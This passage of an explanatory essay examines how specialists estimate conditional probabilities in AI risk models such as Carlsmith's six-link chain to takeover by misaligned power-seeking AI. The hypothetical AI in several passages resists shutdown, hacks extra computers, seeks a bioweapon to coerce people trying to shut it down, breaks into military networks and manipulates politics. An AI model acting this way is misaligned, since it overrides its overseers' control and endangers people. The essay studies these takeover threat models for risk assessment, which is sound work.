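# Can domain specialists estimate AI risk when told to assume misaligned, highly capable AI?

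## What is a specialist asked to estimate when told to assume misaligned AI?

To estimate the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI), researchers often split it into a chain of steps, called *links*, estimate the probability of each one separately, and multiply the probabilities. Some links have little to do with computer science, so a researcher might ask a scholar of war to estimate one. The scholar would assume that there is an AI system more capable than any human organisation, and that it is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The scholar would then estimate how likely that system is to disempower humanity.

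The scholar does not have to say whether such a system will ever exist. That is somebody else's link. The researcher wants a figure for what happens next, supposing that it does exist, and this supposition is the *AI premise*. The scholar's figure is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. If A stands for "such a system exists" and B for "it disempowers humanity", the scholar supplies P(B | A), the probability of B given A. By definition,

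P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

and so P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). With more links the same move repeats:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

The specialist is asked how likely a harm is if misaligned, highly capable AI exists. The chain rule multiplies that estimate by the probability that such AI exists. A specialist who puts that probability at 10%, but thinks the harm would follow half the time, should answer 50%, and the product is 5%. Answering 5% would count the doubt about misaligned AI twice, because the answer would be multiplied by 10% again.

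Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a nuclear accident into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) applies the same principle to AI, advising assessors to break a complex scenario into pieces small enough to pose as specific questions. What each estimate assumes about the other pieces matters as much as how the scenario is divided. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, although a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. When probabilities rise and fall together, multiplying them as if they were independent gives a combined probability that is too low.

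### A chain of six links

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith describes six steps leading to an existential catastrophe by 2070. By existential catastrophe he means, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach.

The chain concerns what he calls an APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware). A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military and political strategy, hacking or persuasion. It plans if it uses a model of the world to make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. It is strategically aware if that model represents with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.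 The Go program AlphaGo counts as a planner but is not strategically aware, because its model covers only the Go board.

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as "unintended behavior that arises specifically in virtue of problems with an AI system's objectives". A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent, not misaligned. He compares misalignment to an employee who steals from the company, and incompetence to one who gives a bad presentation. Much misaligned behaviour would not threaten anyone's future. He gives the example of a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to one town when its designers meant it to supply two. The chain is about misaligned *power-seeking*. The grid system would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to improve its calculations, or resisted people who tried to take it off the grid.

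His six links, which he calls premises, run as follows. Each figure assumes that all the earlier links have come true.

| Link | What the estimator must judge | Figure | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in misaligned ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
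| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power in misaligned ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He was also uncertain about the original figure, and when he used low and high values for the links, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The original figure is also in one sense a lower bound, since AI systems could seize power by routes that skip one of the six links. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the questionnaire for the report's reviewers, asks for rough subjective probabilities for imprecisely worded claims, on the grounds that even these are more useful than words like "plausible".

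Link 5 is the one for the scholar of war, and its AI premise differs from the request at the start. The scholar must also assume that there were strong incentives to build these systems, that safe versions were much harder to make, and that misaligned ones have already done a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. But the premise about capability is weaker. An APS system only has to beat the best humans at some powerful tasks, and Carlsmith stresses that beating the best individuals does not imply beating the best human organisations equipped with the best technology. The original request stipulates a system "more capable than any human organisation". An estimate made under one premise therefore does not answer the question under the other, and is hard to use unless its exact AI premise is reported with it.

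Who answers also matters a good deal, because a reasonable person could put link 5 much higher or lower. Doubling it to 80% would double the total to about 10%, and cutting it to 4% would reduce the total to about half a percent. The total changes in proportion to any link, but link 6 has almost no room to rise.

### Giving each link to a discipline

Carlsmith filled in all six figures himself. The *matching proposal* would instead give each link to the discipline that studies it. People who train neural networks know a good deal about links 1 and 3, but their work doesn't teach them how wars end or how an epidemic spreads, and link 5 may depend on both. A virologist or a historian of war would also usually come from outside the circle of people Carlsmith talked to most about these questions, who he worried were heavily selected for being concerned about AI risk. Some critics of the focus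 on extinction also think AI calls for several disciplines at once. Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023) present their essay *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* as a collaboration of that kind.

One plausible allocation would give link 1 to machine learning researchers and people who study the cost of computing, and link 2 to economists of automation. Link 3 spans several fields, because how hard it is to build a safe system is a technical question, while whether a firm would find an unsafe one attractive to deploy is a question for people who study organisations, competition and regulation. Link 4 suits security specialists and scholars of industrial accidents, who know how often early warnings lead to repairs. Link 6 belongs to moral philosophers, since it concerns how bad an outcome would be, which no number of past cases could settle.

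Link 5 spans several disciplines. Carlsmith's list of ways a misaligned system might gain power includes hacking, money, human labour bought or coerced, influence over politics, new technology, and weapons, including biological ones. A scholar of war can speak to a few of these. Matching questions to disciplines properly would require splitting link 5 into smaller links. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that narrow questions are easier to answer and show where a scenario has its bottlenecks, but that experts may each picture a different mechanism behind their own question. The combined figure can then fail to describe any coherent scenario. This problem seems especially likely when separate departments work on separate links.

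Existing risk studies already practise the matching proposal in part. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on Bayesian networks, comes closest to stating it in general terms. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a conditional probability table for each variable. The chapter argues that because these models are modular, different experts can contribute specialised knowledge without understanding every part of the system.

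Murray and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, come closer to doing it. They model a cyberattack as a number of attackers, a number of attempts per attacker, a series of steps that must each succeed, and the resulting damage. They then recruit people who know both AI and the field in question, and ask them conditional questions. For example, they ask how likely a criminal group with full access to a language model is to develop a given type of malware, if a given task is the hardest coding task the model can solve. This AI premise is unusually concrete because the experts can read the benchmark task. But experts are matched to the field as a whole rather than to each question. A single panel answers every question in a risk model, because estimating one parameter helps with the next, and one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work.

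The need for expertise in both a domain and AI complicates the matching proposal. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that human specialists give the most valid estimates, but also that meaningful estimates need people with both deep domain knowledge and enough understanding of AI, who are rarer still. A virologist who has barely used a language model may not be the right person to ask about epidemics that involve AI. This report later discusses whether the proposal survives such difficulties.

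### What specialists know, and how to get it out of them

A discipline mostly contributes a stock of past cases to its link. To estimate how likely rebels are to win a civil war, for example, a specialist can count the rebel victories in earlier civil wars. The set of past wars treated as comparable is the *reference class*, and the share that the rebels won is the *base rate*. The base rate depends heavily on the reference class, and may be different for all civil wars on record than for those since 1945. A specialist's skill lies partly in knowing which past cases resemble the present one.

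A small test by Murray and colleagues gives some idea of how useful this knowledge is. While estimating the risk of cyberattacks without AI, they sent a security expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three. One expert and three planted errors are weak evidence, but the result is what one would hope to see from someone who knows the record.

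When there are too few past cases to calculate a probability, researchers use *expert elicitation*, a structured way to collect and combine experts' probability estimates. In the variant of the Delphi method that Murray and colleagues use, each expert first answers alone, giving a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them in private, and the researchers combine the revised answers. A much larger Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), collected the judgements of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if things carried on as usual, where catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Elicitation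 makes judgements more systematic, but it cannot supply cases that nobody has seen. Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no prior data on which to calibrate, that is, to match their stated probabilities to how often things happen.

An alternative to specialists is *superforecasters*, generalists with a strong measured record on short-range forecasting questions. They have also estimated Carlsmith's six links, and their total was well below his. Workshop participants told Jackson and colleagues that superforecasters can compete with domain specialists on certain tasks, but doubted that they could do so on highly technical and novel questions about AI. Murray and colleagues give them a supporting role, probing the specialists' reasoning during the discussion.

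### AI as a tool and AI as an actor

"Assume highly capable AI" can mean two things. Under the premise of *AI as a tool*, humans choose the goal and AI helps them reach it. Under the premise of *AI as an actor*, the AI system itself pursues aims its makers did not intend. Lazar and colleagues make the same distinction when they contrast a rogue AI with a "rogue human" assisted by AI, and they expect the human to be capable of any given harm much sooner. Carlsmith's 5% estimate concerns AI as an actor and leaves out scenarios in which AI empowers the wrong people.

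When AI is a tool, a biologist might be asked how much the chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would rise if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. Murray and colleagues describe existing estimates of this kind. With AI as an actor, the biologist would have to consider a system that no pathogen can infect and that seeks a biological weapon for its own purposes, perhaps to coerce people who are trying to shut it down.

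A security specialist could be asked about a criminal group that uses a language model, or about an AI system that breaks into computers to run more copies of itself. The break-ins may look much the same to the victim. But specialists judge which targets attract attackers, and when attackers give up, based on motives such as the criminal group's desire for money, so their judgment may not apply to the AI system.

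Lazar and colleagues' political example is power-hungry governments that use AI to undermine individual and collective freedom, a familiar kind of actor with a new tool. Carlsmith describes AI systems that would themselves manipulate public debate, lobby, weaken institutions or back a dictator. He adds that in open conflict, such a system might lack the "return address" that mutually assured destruction requires.

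Risk is easier to estimate under the tool premise because there is a baseline. The estimator can start from what people achieve without AI and add the *uplift*, which is how much access to AI raises a person's or group's chance of completing a task, though uplift may be hard to measure. Murray and colleagues say that scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system have no such baseline, and Jackson and colleagues say that these scenarios have no historical analogues. Jackson and colleagues also find that even in security, where records are comparatively good, the standard frameworks suit human-driven threats and do not account for AI systems that are themselves the attackers.

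A specialist's expertise on a link comes from past cases, almost all of which involved human actors. It is unclear how much of that expertise applies when the specialist is told to assume that the actor is an AI.

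## Can a probability mean anything when no comparable case exists?

There are no past AI takeovers to count. If a probability means nothing without past cases, it hardly matters which discipline supplies the figure for link 5. But people who call a probability meaningless may instead mean that the event has no clear definition, that the figure conflicts with the estimator's other beliefs, that no evidence would change it, or that nobody has shown they can make such estimates accurately.

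### What an assessor can check without a precedent

An event is clearly defined if two people who saw everything that happened would agree on whether it occurred. Carlsmith's link 4 is fairly clear by this test because it specifies $1 trillion of damage, though people could still disagree about whether misaligned power-seeking caused it. "AI goes badly" is not clear at all. A careful reader can check a definition by thinking of borderline outcomes, without needing any past cases.

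Checking whether probabilities are consistent doesn't require past cases either. Suppose a security specialist gives a 60% chance that hackers will black out a certain city for at least a week, and a 40% chance that they will black it out for at least a day. These figures are inconsistent, because every week-long blackout is also a day-long one and so can't be more likely. The Brier score penalizes this inconsistency. It squares the gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The specialist's total score is 0.52 if both events happen, 0.52 if neither does, and 0.72 if the blackout lasts at least a day but less than a week. Someone who answered 50% to both questions would score 0.50 in every case. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti studied this kind of guaranteed loss, and *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) sets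 out the general result that, under the Brier score and a family of similar scores, some other forecast beats an inconsistent one whatever happens, but no forecast always beats a consistent one.

Consistency is also associated with accuracy, at least among automated forecasters. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores, and proposed using consistency to compare forecasters on questions that will not resolve for years. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) adjusted a forecaster's answers to make them consistent with each other. On nearly 1,600 questions with known answers, this improved the Brier score by 9 to 10%, a modest gain given that one measure of inconsistency (whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%) fell by about 90%. A person can also be perfectly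 consistent and still be certain of something false.

An assessor can check whether an estimate responds to evidence by asking the specialist beforehand what would raise or lower it, and by how much, and then comparing those answers with how the estimate changes as evidence arrives. The check works without a precedent, but only if relevant evidence arrives in time to be useful.

An assessor needs many outcomes to judge whether an estimate of 30% was accurate, because one outcome is weak evidence, and for AI takeover there are none. If the estimate is conditional, the assessor also can't score it unless the condition occurs. At most, the assessor can look at the specialist's record on other questions and judge whether the skill would carry over.

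### The case against AI extinction estimates

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) mostly criticize the accuracy of AI risk estimates. They do not object in principle to giving unique events a probability, and they are happy for academics and companies to make such forecasts. They object to basing public policy on them, because a government that restricts AI development burdens people who may reasonably disagree and owes them more justification than a bare number.

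Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as a car insurer does, but human extinction caused by AI has no reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but they think we can learn nothing from these about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is to derive the probability from a trusted theory, but there is no such theory of technological progress and governance. The third is to rely on personal judgment backed by a track record. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the median superforecaster said 0.38%.

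Narayanan and Kapoor use asteroids as a contrasting case. No recorded asteroid strike has ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. They know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can extrapolate to large impacts. They can then use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor say this works only because the system is purely physical.

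Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it would take a very long track record to show that a forecaster overstates rare risks. In their example, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates rare risks, sometimes enormously. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score, each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score (which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred), or about a trillion under the Brier score.

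Let ε be G's floor, here 0.01. F and G differ on only a fraction ε of events. On those events, F's expected advantage is of order ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score, so averaged over all events it is of order ε² and ε³ respectively. Luck gives each forecaster's scores a variance of about 0.1, so after N forecasts the noise in the comparison is about √(0.1/N). For the noise to be smaller than the advantage, N has to be of order 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸, under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶, or 10¹², under the Brier score.

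However, this assumes that F and G forecast different sets of events, so most of the noise comes from luck in how the two sets turn out. If they answer the same questions, they share that luck, and their scores are identical wherever the true probability is above 1%, so nearly all the noise disappears from the comparison. Under the logarithmic score, F's average advantage is then about ε²/4 per question, with a standard deviation of about ε/2, and roughly 11/ε² questions, or about 110,000, are enough. The Brier score gives a similar figure. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, around 1,100 are enough, and an insurer, for instance, could collect about that many. So it is too strong to call this kind of error "simply empirically undetectable".

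Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case against applying the insurer's record to AI. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would start preparing, because skill at predicting elections has no obvious bearing on whether aliens will land.

### Does the argument reach single links?

Narayanan and Kapoor criticize estimates of the total probability that AI causes human extinction. Under the matching proposal, a specialist estimates only one link, and most of Carlsmith's links do not look like rare events. His figures run from 40% to 95%, a range in which F and G would give the same answers. The argument about track records therefore gives little reason to doubt estimates of these links, unless the specialist thinks the true figure for one is very low, such as one in ten thousand for link 5.

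The lack of a reference class also affects some links much more than others. Link 1 is about what will become possible and affordable by a certain date, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, on which forecasters can build up a record. For link 2, there is a long history of firms deciding whether to automate, and for link 4 there are at least records of expensive accidents and cyberattacks. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument undermines estimates for link 5 the most. They found no quantitative models in tournament participants' written reasons, especially for how likely bad outcomes are once powerful AI exists.

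If link 5 could be anywhere between 0.4% and 40%, the product has the same hundredfold range even if people know the other five links exactly. Separate figures would still be useful because they show which links are uncertain. The asteroid estimate also combines links, including how often large asteroids arrive and what happens when they do. Each of these rests on observations, even though nobody has seen the whole sequence.

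In a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, agrees that many serious risks lack a clear reference class. For nuclear escalation, the record consists of a few close calls and only one war in which nuclear weapons were used. People still have to think about that risk, and she argues that probabilities help, for example by making them say how much a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea would change the odds. The alternative is words like "negligible", which readers interpret in very different ways.

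In her example, a sceptic puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. Then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic had given such an attack a 1% chance and raises their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The worried person had given it an 80% chance and raises theirs only to 10.2%. The size of each shift reflects how well the attack fitted what that person already expected.

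The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it happens is one in 100,000, already ten times the total risk the sceptic began with. This mistake rather helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only called the risk "very low".

Her reply works well for definition, consistency and responsiveness, but less well for accuracy. She notes that Metaculus forecasters put the chance of Russia invading Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. But states have invaded their neighbours many times, and the forecasters knew what preparations for an invasion look like. It isn't clear that anyone knows what an AI system's preparations to take power would look like.

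### Too many reference classes

AI takeover, like every event, belongs to many reference classes. A fifty-year-old smoker who cycles to work belongs to the classes of fifty-year-olds, smokers and cyclists, and each has its own death rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and people often treat it as a difficulty only for those who define probability as a frequency. Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of it affect every account of probability informative enough to guide action. A virologist who describes an estimate as a personal degree of belief still faces the problem because, as *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) points out, one still has to decide which objective facts should constrain the belief.

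Hájek's partial solution is to treat conditional probability as the basic notion. On this view, a smoker has no single probability of surviving the decade, only a probability given that he smokes, another given that he cycles, and so on. Telling specialists to assume misaligned, highly capable AI supplies part of the condition in the same way. But Hájek concedes that someone still has to decide which of these probabilities to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of a reference class for AI a matter of degree.

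Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to find out how bad the problem is for AI by collecting as many candidate classes as he could. He wanted priors, meaning starting estimates that a person would then adjust in the light of more specific arguments. For human extinction caused by superhuman AI by 2070, he got priors anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. For the share of humanity's resources that such AI would control, he got 5% to 60%. These are the classes behind the extinction figures, with his results for a fifty-year period:

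| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Share of other species (or genera) that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
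| Existing AI systems | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |

The choice of class explains much of the spread. The highest figure for capable species is more than a thousand times the highest figure for asteroids and the like. But the figures also vary widely within a class, even when they are based on the same extinctions. About half of all species of large animals, including mammoths and giant sloths, died out shortly after humans arrived. As far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other great apes have driven no species to extinction, so for the class "great apes" he divides that half by eight and gets about 6%. For "primates" he divides it by 450 and gets 0.1%.

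The figures for inventions are even more sensitive to judgment, because no invention has ever caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which after n inventions and no extinctions implies a 0.5/(n + 1) chance that the next one causes extinction. Counting seven threatening inventions in history gives about 6%, and counting eighty gives about 0.6%. The result also depends heavily on the method used to average his extinction classes. An arithmetic mean gives 3.75%, while a geometric mean, which gives small values more influence, gives 0.03%.

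Critics of this method call it "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other's examples with its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that a collection like this at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. That seems right. Someone who thinks extinction is likely is probably relying on what humans did to other animals, and can then defend that comparison. Freitas-Groff puts the most weight on the species class, on intuitive grounds.

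Freitas-Groff's resource figures draw on measures such as the share of land that humans use and government spending as a share of the economy. He notes that AI control of resources could in theory leave people better off, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of Carlsmith's link 5. His extinction priors also lack link 5's assumption that the AI is misaligned.

The exercise also shows a limit to what a domain specialist can add. An ecologist can say how many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and argue about whether hunting or climate killed them. But ecology doesn't settle whether AI would be to humans what humans were to mammoths, or whether to divide by eight or by 450. Those choices moved the estimate far more than a better count of extinct mammals would.

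### Is there one correct probability?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026), an essay on a discussion site, argues that the disagreement would persist even among ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical, but according to the essay, the probability of AI catastrophe is not.

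The argument starts from Bayes' rule in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much better one framework predicted the evidence than its rival did. Suppose one person gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a framework in which AI ends in disaster, and another gives the same odds in favour of a reassuring framework. If both frameworks predicted everything that has happened in AI so far equally well, the ratio is 1 and neither person's odds change. The essay argues that averaging over many intermediate models need not bring the two together, because ideal reasoners give more initial weight to explanations that are simple to state, and each framework makes different explanations simple, so whole groups of models gain or lose weight together.

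New evidence may not help either, because people using the two frameworks can interpret it in opposite ways. In the essay's hypothetical example, a new model finds many previously unknown security flaws. One person concludes that AI capabilities are growing faster than our ability to control them, and raises the estimate of risk. The other sees the discovery as a warning that will push governments to regulate in time, and lowers the estimate.

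A separate objection concerns the definition of existential risk, which often means something like the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No one can confirm that a loss is permanent by watching for a finite time, because recovery might come later, so any workable test will misjudge some futures. This is a fair criticism of "permanently" in link 5, but researchers can largely avoid it by asking about disempowerment that lasts at least fifty years. That question is not quite the same, but a historian could try to answer it.

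One reader objected to the main argument with a variation on the asteroid example. The inhabitants of a planet that had never been struck could still use physics to work out what would happen if a moon-sized object were heading for them. The reader argued that people who disagree about AI likewise appeal to theories of algorithms, economics and politics, all of which make predictions about the present. The essay's author replied that the inhabitants agree on the mechanism, whereas the disagreement about AI is over the mechanism.

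The objection seems stronger than this reply allows. The argument depends on the two frameworks predicting the evidence equally well, and often they don't. According to the essay, even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors untouched. But a framework that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% a year gives a thousand years without one a chance of only about 1 in 23,000, so its supporters would have to give it up. The person who reads the security flaws as a useful warning is also predicting that regulation will follow, and others can check that within a few years. The essay is more convincing about short periods. Ten years without a catastrophe would barely count against the same framework, which gives that outcome a 90% chance, and policymakers may not have much longer than that.

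Even if *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* is right, it supports giving a range instead of a single figure, rather than declining to estimate. Its proposed remedy also suits an approach based on links. Rival camps would agree in advance on observable events that must precede a catastrophe, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources, and on which way each event should move the estimate. Carlsmith's link 4 is roughly an event of this kind. Two people could disagree completely about link 5 and still agree on how to tell whether link 4 had come true.

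### A test for past cases

Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a forecast from past cases is only as good as the similarity between the process that produced those cases and the process that will produce the next one. Coin tosses are very similar to each other, car accidents somewhat less so, and international crises less still. For AI risk, the difference that comes up most often is that the past cases had human actors. For any record a specialist relies on, the question is therefore whether the process that produced the past cases would run the same way if the actor were not human.

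A specialist will usually have to ask whether past cases apply to individual parts of a link. Once a virus is spreading from person to person, its spread doesn't depend on who released it, so records of past epidemics still apply. Records of how often groups with dangerous pathogens decided to use them don't transfer as easily, because those groups feared infection, arrest and the loss of supporters, which may not deter an AI. The same issue arises with Freitas-Groff's species class. Humans drove out other animals through hunting, predators and disease, and he sets these details aside because he considers them all ways of using an environment without regard for its other inhabitants. The class transfers if that general description captures what caused the extinctions, but it may not if hunting for food was what mattered.

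When AI is a tool, a human still chooses the target and fears prison, so records of attackers' motives should mostly still apply. Records of their ability may not, because a past shortage of skilled attackers is weaker evidence once AI can supply the skill. When AI is the actor, the records of motives are also in doubt. Where a record doesn't apply, a specialist can still estimate a probability, but should give a much wider range and say which part of the estimate no longer rests on past cases.

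## Can people reason correctly from an AI premise they find unlikely or vague?

A specialist with excellent records of past cases can still give a poor estimate by interpreting the AI premise in the wrong way. Suppose a historian of war has to assume that a misaligned AI system has broken into the command networks of several armies, and then estimate how likely it is to win the conflict that follows. The historian could treat the premise like a reliable news report and ask how the break-in happened. Perhaps the system is extraordinarily good at hacking, the armies had grown careless, or some officers helped, and each explanation changes the odds. Alternatively, the historian could picture the world as it is now and simply add the break-in, leaving the armies as careful and the AI as limited as before.

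For example, a bank manager who arrives in the morning and finds the vault's outer door open will guess that a thief knew the codes, and will worry about the safe inside. But merely imagining the door open, with everything else as it was the night before, gives the manager no new reason to worry about the safe.

For the chain rule, a specialist should estimate P(B | A) as if they had just learned that A is true. This probability is an average over all the ways A could be true, weighted by how likely each one is. If most of the likely ways an AI could get into military networks involve a very capable AI, the historian's estimate should mostly be about very capable AI.

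### Supposing and learning

The philosopher Frank Ramsey described conditional statements in much the same way. In a footnote quoted in *Williamson on indicatives and suppositional heuristics*, he says that two people who are unsure whether p is true, and are arguing about whether q will happen if it is, are "adding *p* hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and fixing their degrees of belief in q given p. The philosopher Timothy Williamson turns this into a procedure in which a person supposes the premise, works out its consequences using imagination, background knowledge and deduction, and checks whether the conclusion is among them.

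Background knowledge is where a sceptical specialist runs into trouble. Ramsey's two people are in doubt about p. Someone who is nearly certain that no AI could break into a military network has many beliefs behind that certainty, about networks, AI and the habits of officers. To add the premise they must give up some of these beliefs, and they have to decide which. (Someone who gives the premise a probability of exactly zero can't answer at all, because the formula would then divide by zero.)

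Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, tested whether people estimate the same probabilities when they suppose something as when they learn it. In the first experiment, 40 Princeton undergraduates glimpsed decks of 20 cards, each card showing a dog or a duck and a green or yellow square. A student then drew a card face down. Half the students saw part of the card, for instance that it was green, and estimated the chance that the hidden part showed a dog. The others saw none of the card and estimated the chance of a dog *supposing* that the card was green. Both groups had the same information about the deck, so their estimates should have been equally good. But the students who supposed missed the true figure by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for those who learned. In a second experiment with different decks, the average errors were 21 and 13 points.

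The third experiment is closer to a specialist's task because it concerned one-off events. Sixty students estimated the chance that Bill Clinton had won (or lost) a particular swing state in the 1992 presidential election. The average estimate was 64% among students who first saw on an election website that he had won (or lost) another state, 53% among those who only supposed it, and 51% among those given no premise. Supposing the result had almost no effect on the estimates, while seeing it had a large effect. Students who saw the result were also more accurate, with an average Brier penalty of 0.18. The average for those who supposed it was 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time.

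Zhao and colleagues suggest that the participants who were told to suppose the premise had a "deficit of imagination" and couldn't simulate believing it. As an example, they ask the reader to suppose that lions are roaming the neighbourhood, and to say in advance how likely other events would then seem.

Each group had only 20 students. Most of the students were born around the time of the election, so a historian of war would presumably have a better idea of how one fact bears on another. But an AI system that defeats an army is harder to imagine than a Clinton win in Ohio. If specialists make the same mistake, their conditional estimates will be too close to their estimates without the premise. Those who think AI takeover is very unlikely will then underestimate the probability of link 5, the disempowerment of humanity.

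### Three kinds of AI

A vague premise can cause the same error even when the specialist finds it likely. Suppose the premise is just "highly capable, misaligned AI", and that this covers three kinds of system. The AI must first gain critical access, say to power grids and military networks, and then defeat a coordinated response by governments. The figures are invented.

| Kind of AI | Weight | Chance of gaining access | Chance of defeating the response, given access |
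|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 2% | 1% |
| Middling | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Strong | 10% | 90% | 80% |

For the first link, a security specialist averages the chances of access using the weights:

0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.012 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.192

So the chance of access is about 19%. A scholar of war who uses the same weights for the second link gets

0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.146

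or about 15%. But the second link assumes that the AI has already gained access, and weak systems hardly ever do. The scholar should first work out what kind of AI is likely to have got that far, by dividing each term in the first sum by the total:

- weak: 0.012 / 0.192 = 6.25%
- middling: 0.09 / 0.192 = 46.9%
- strong: 0.09 / 0.192 = 46.9%

With these new weights, the second link is

0.0625 × 0.01 + 0.469 × 0.20 + 0.469 × 0.80 ≈ 0.469

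or about 47%. Multiplying the two links gives 9%, where the old weights would have given 2.8%. The 9% is easy to confirm by following each kind of AI through both links and adding up the results (0.012% for weak, 1.8% for middling and 7.2% for strong systems).

The scholar who said 15% did the arithmetic correctly but answered a different question, which was what would happen if a careless operator gave critical access to an AI picked at random, regardless of its ability. That question merely stipulates the break-in. A scholar who instead treats the break-in as evidence learns something about the AI from its success.

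The estimate gets worse if the two specialists each picture a single kind of AI and don't tell each other which. If the security specialist pictures the strong system and the scholar of war pictures the weak one, the product is 90% × 1% = 0.9%. If they both picture the strong system it is 72%, and if they both picture the weak one it is 0.02%. The 0.9% doesn't describe a single AI, because it combines the strong system's chance of getting in with the weak system's chance of succeeding once inside. The product can also be too high. If the security specialist pictures a middling system and the scholar of war pictures a strong one, it is 24%, far above the correct 9%.

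A coordinator could avoid much of this by describing the three kinds of AI and asking each specialist for a figure for each kind. The coordinator could then do the reweighting with simple arithmetic, and neither specialist would need a view on how likely each kind is. Some of the problem would remain, because "strong" systems would also differ from one another, and those that gained access would tend to be the strongest.

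### The multiple-stage fallacy

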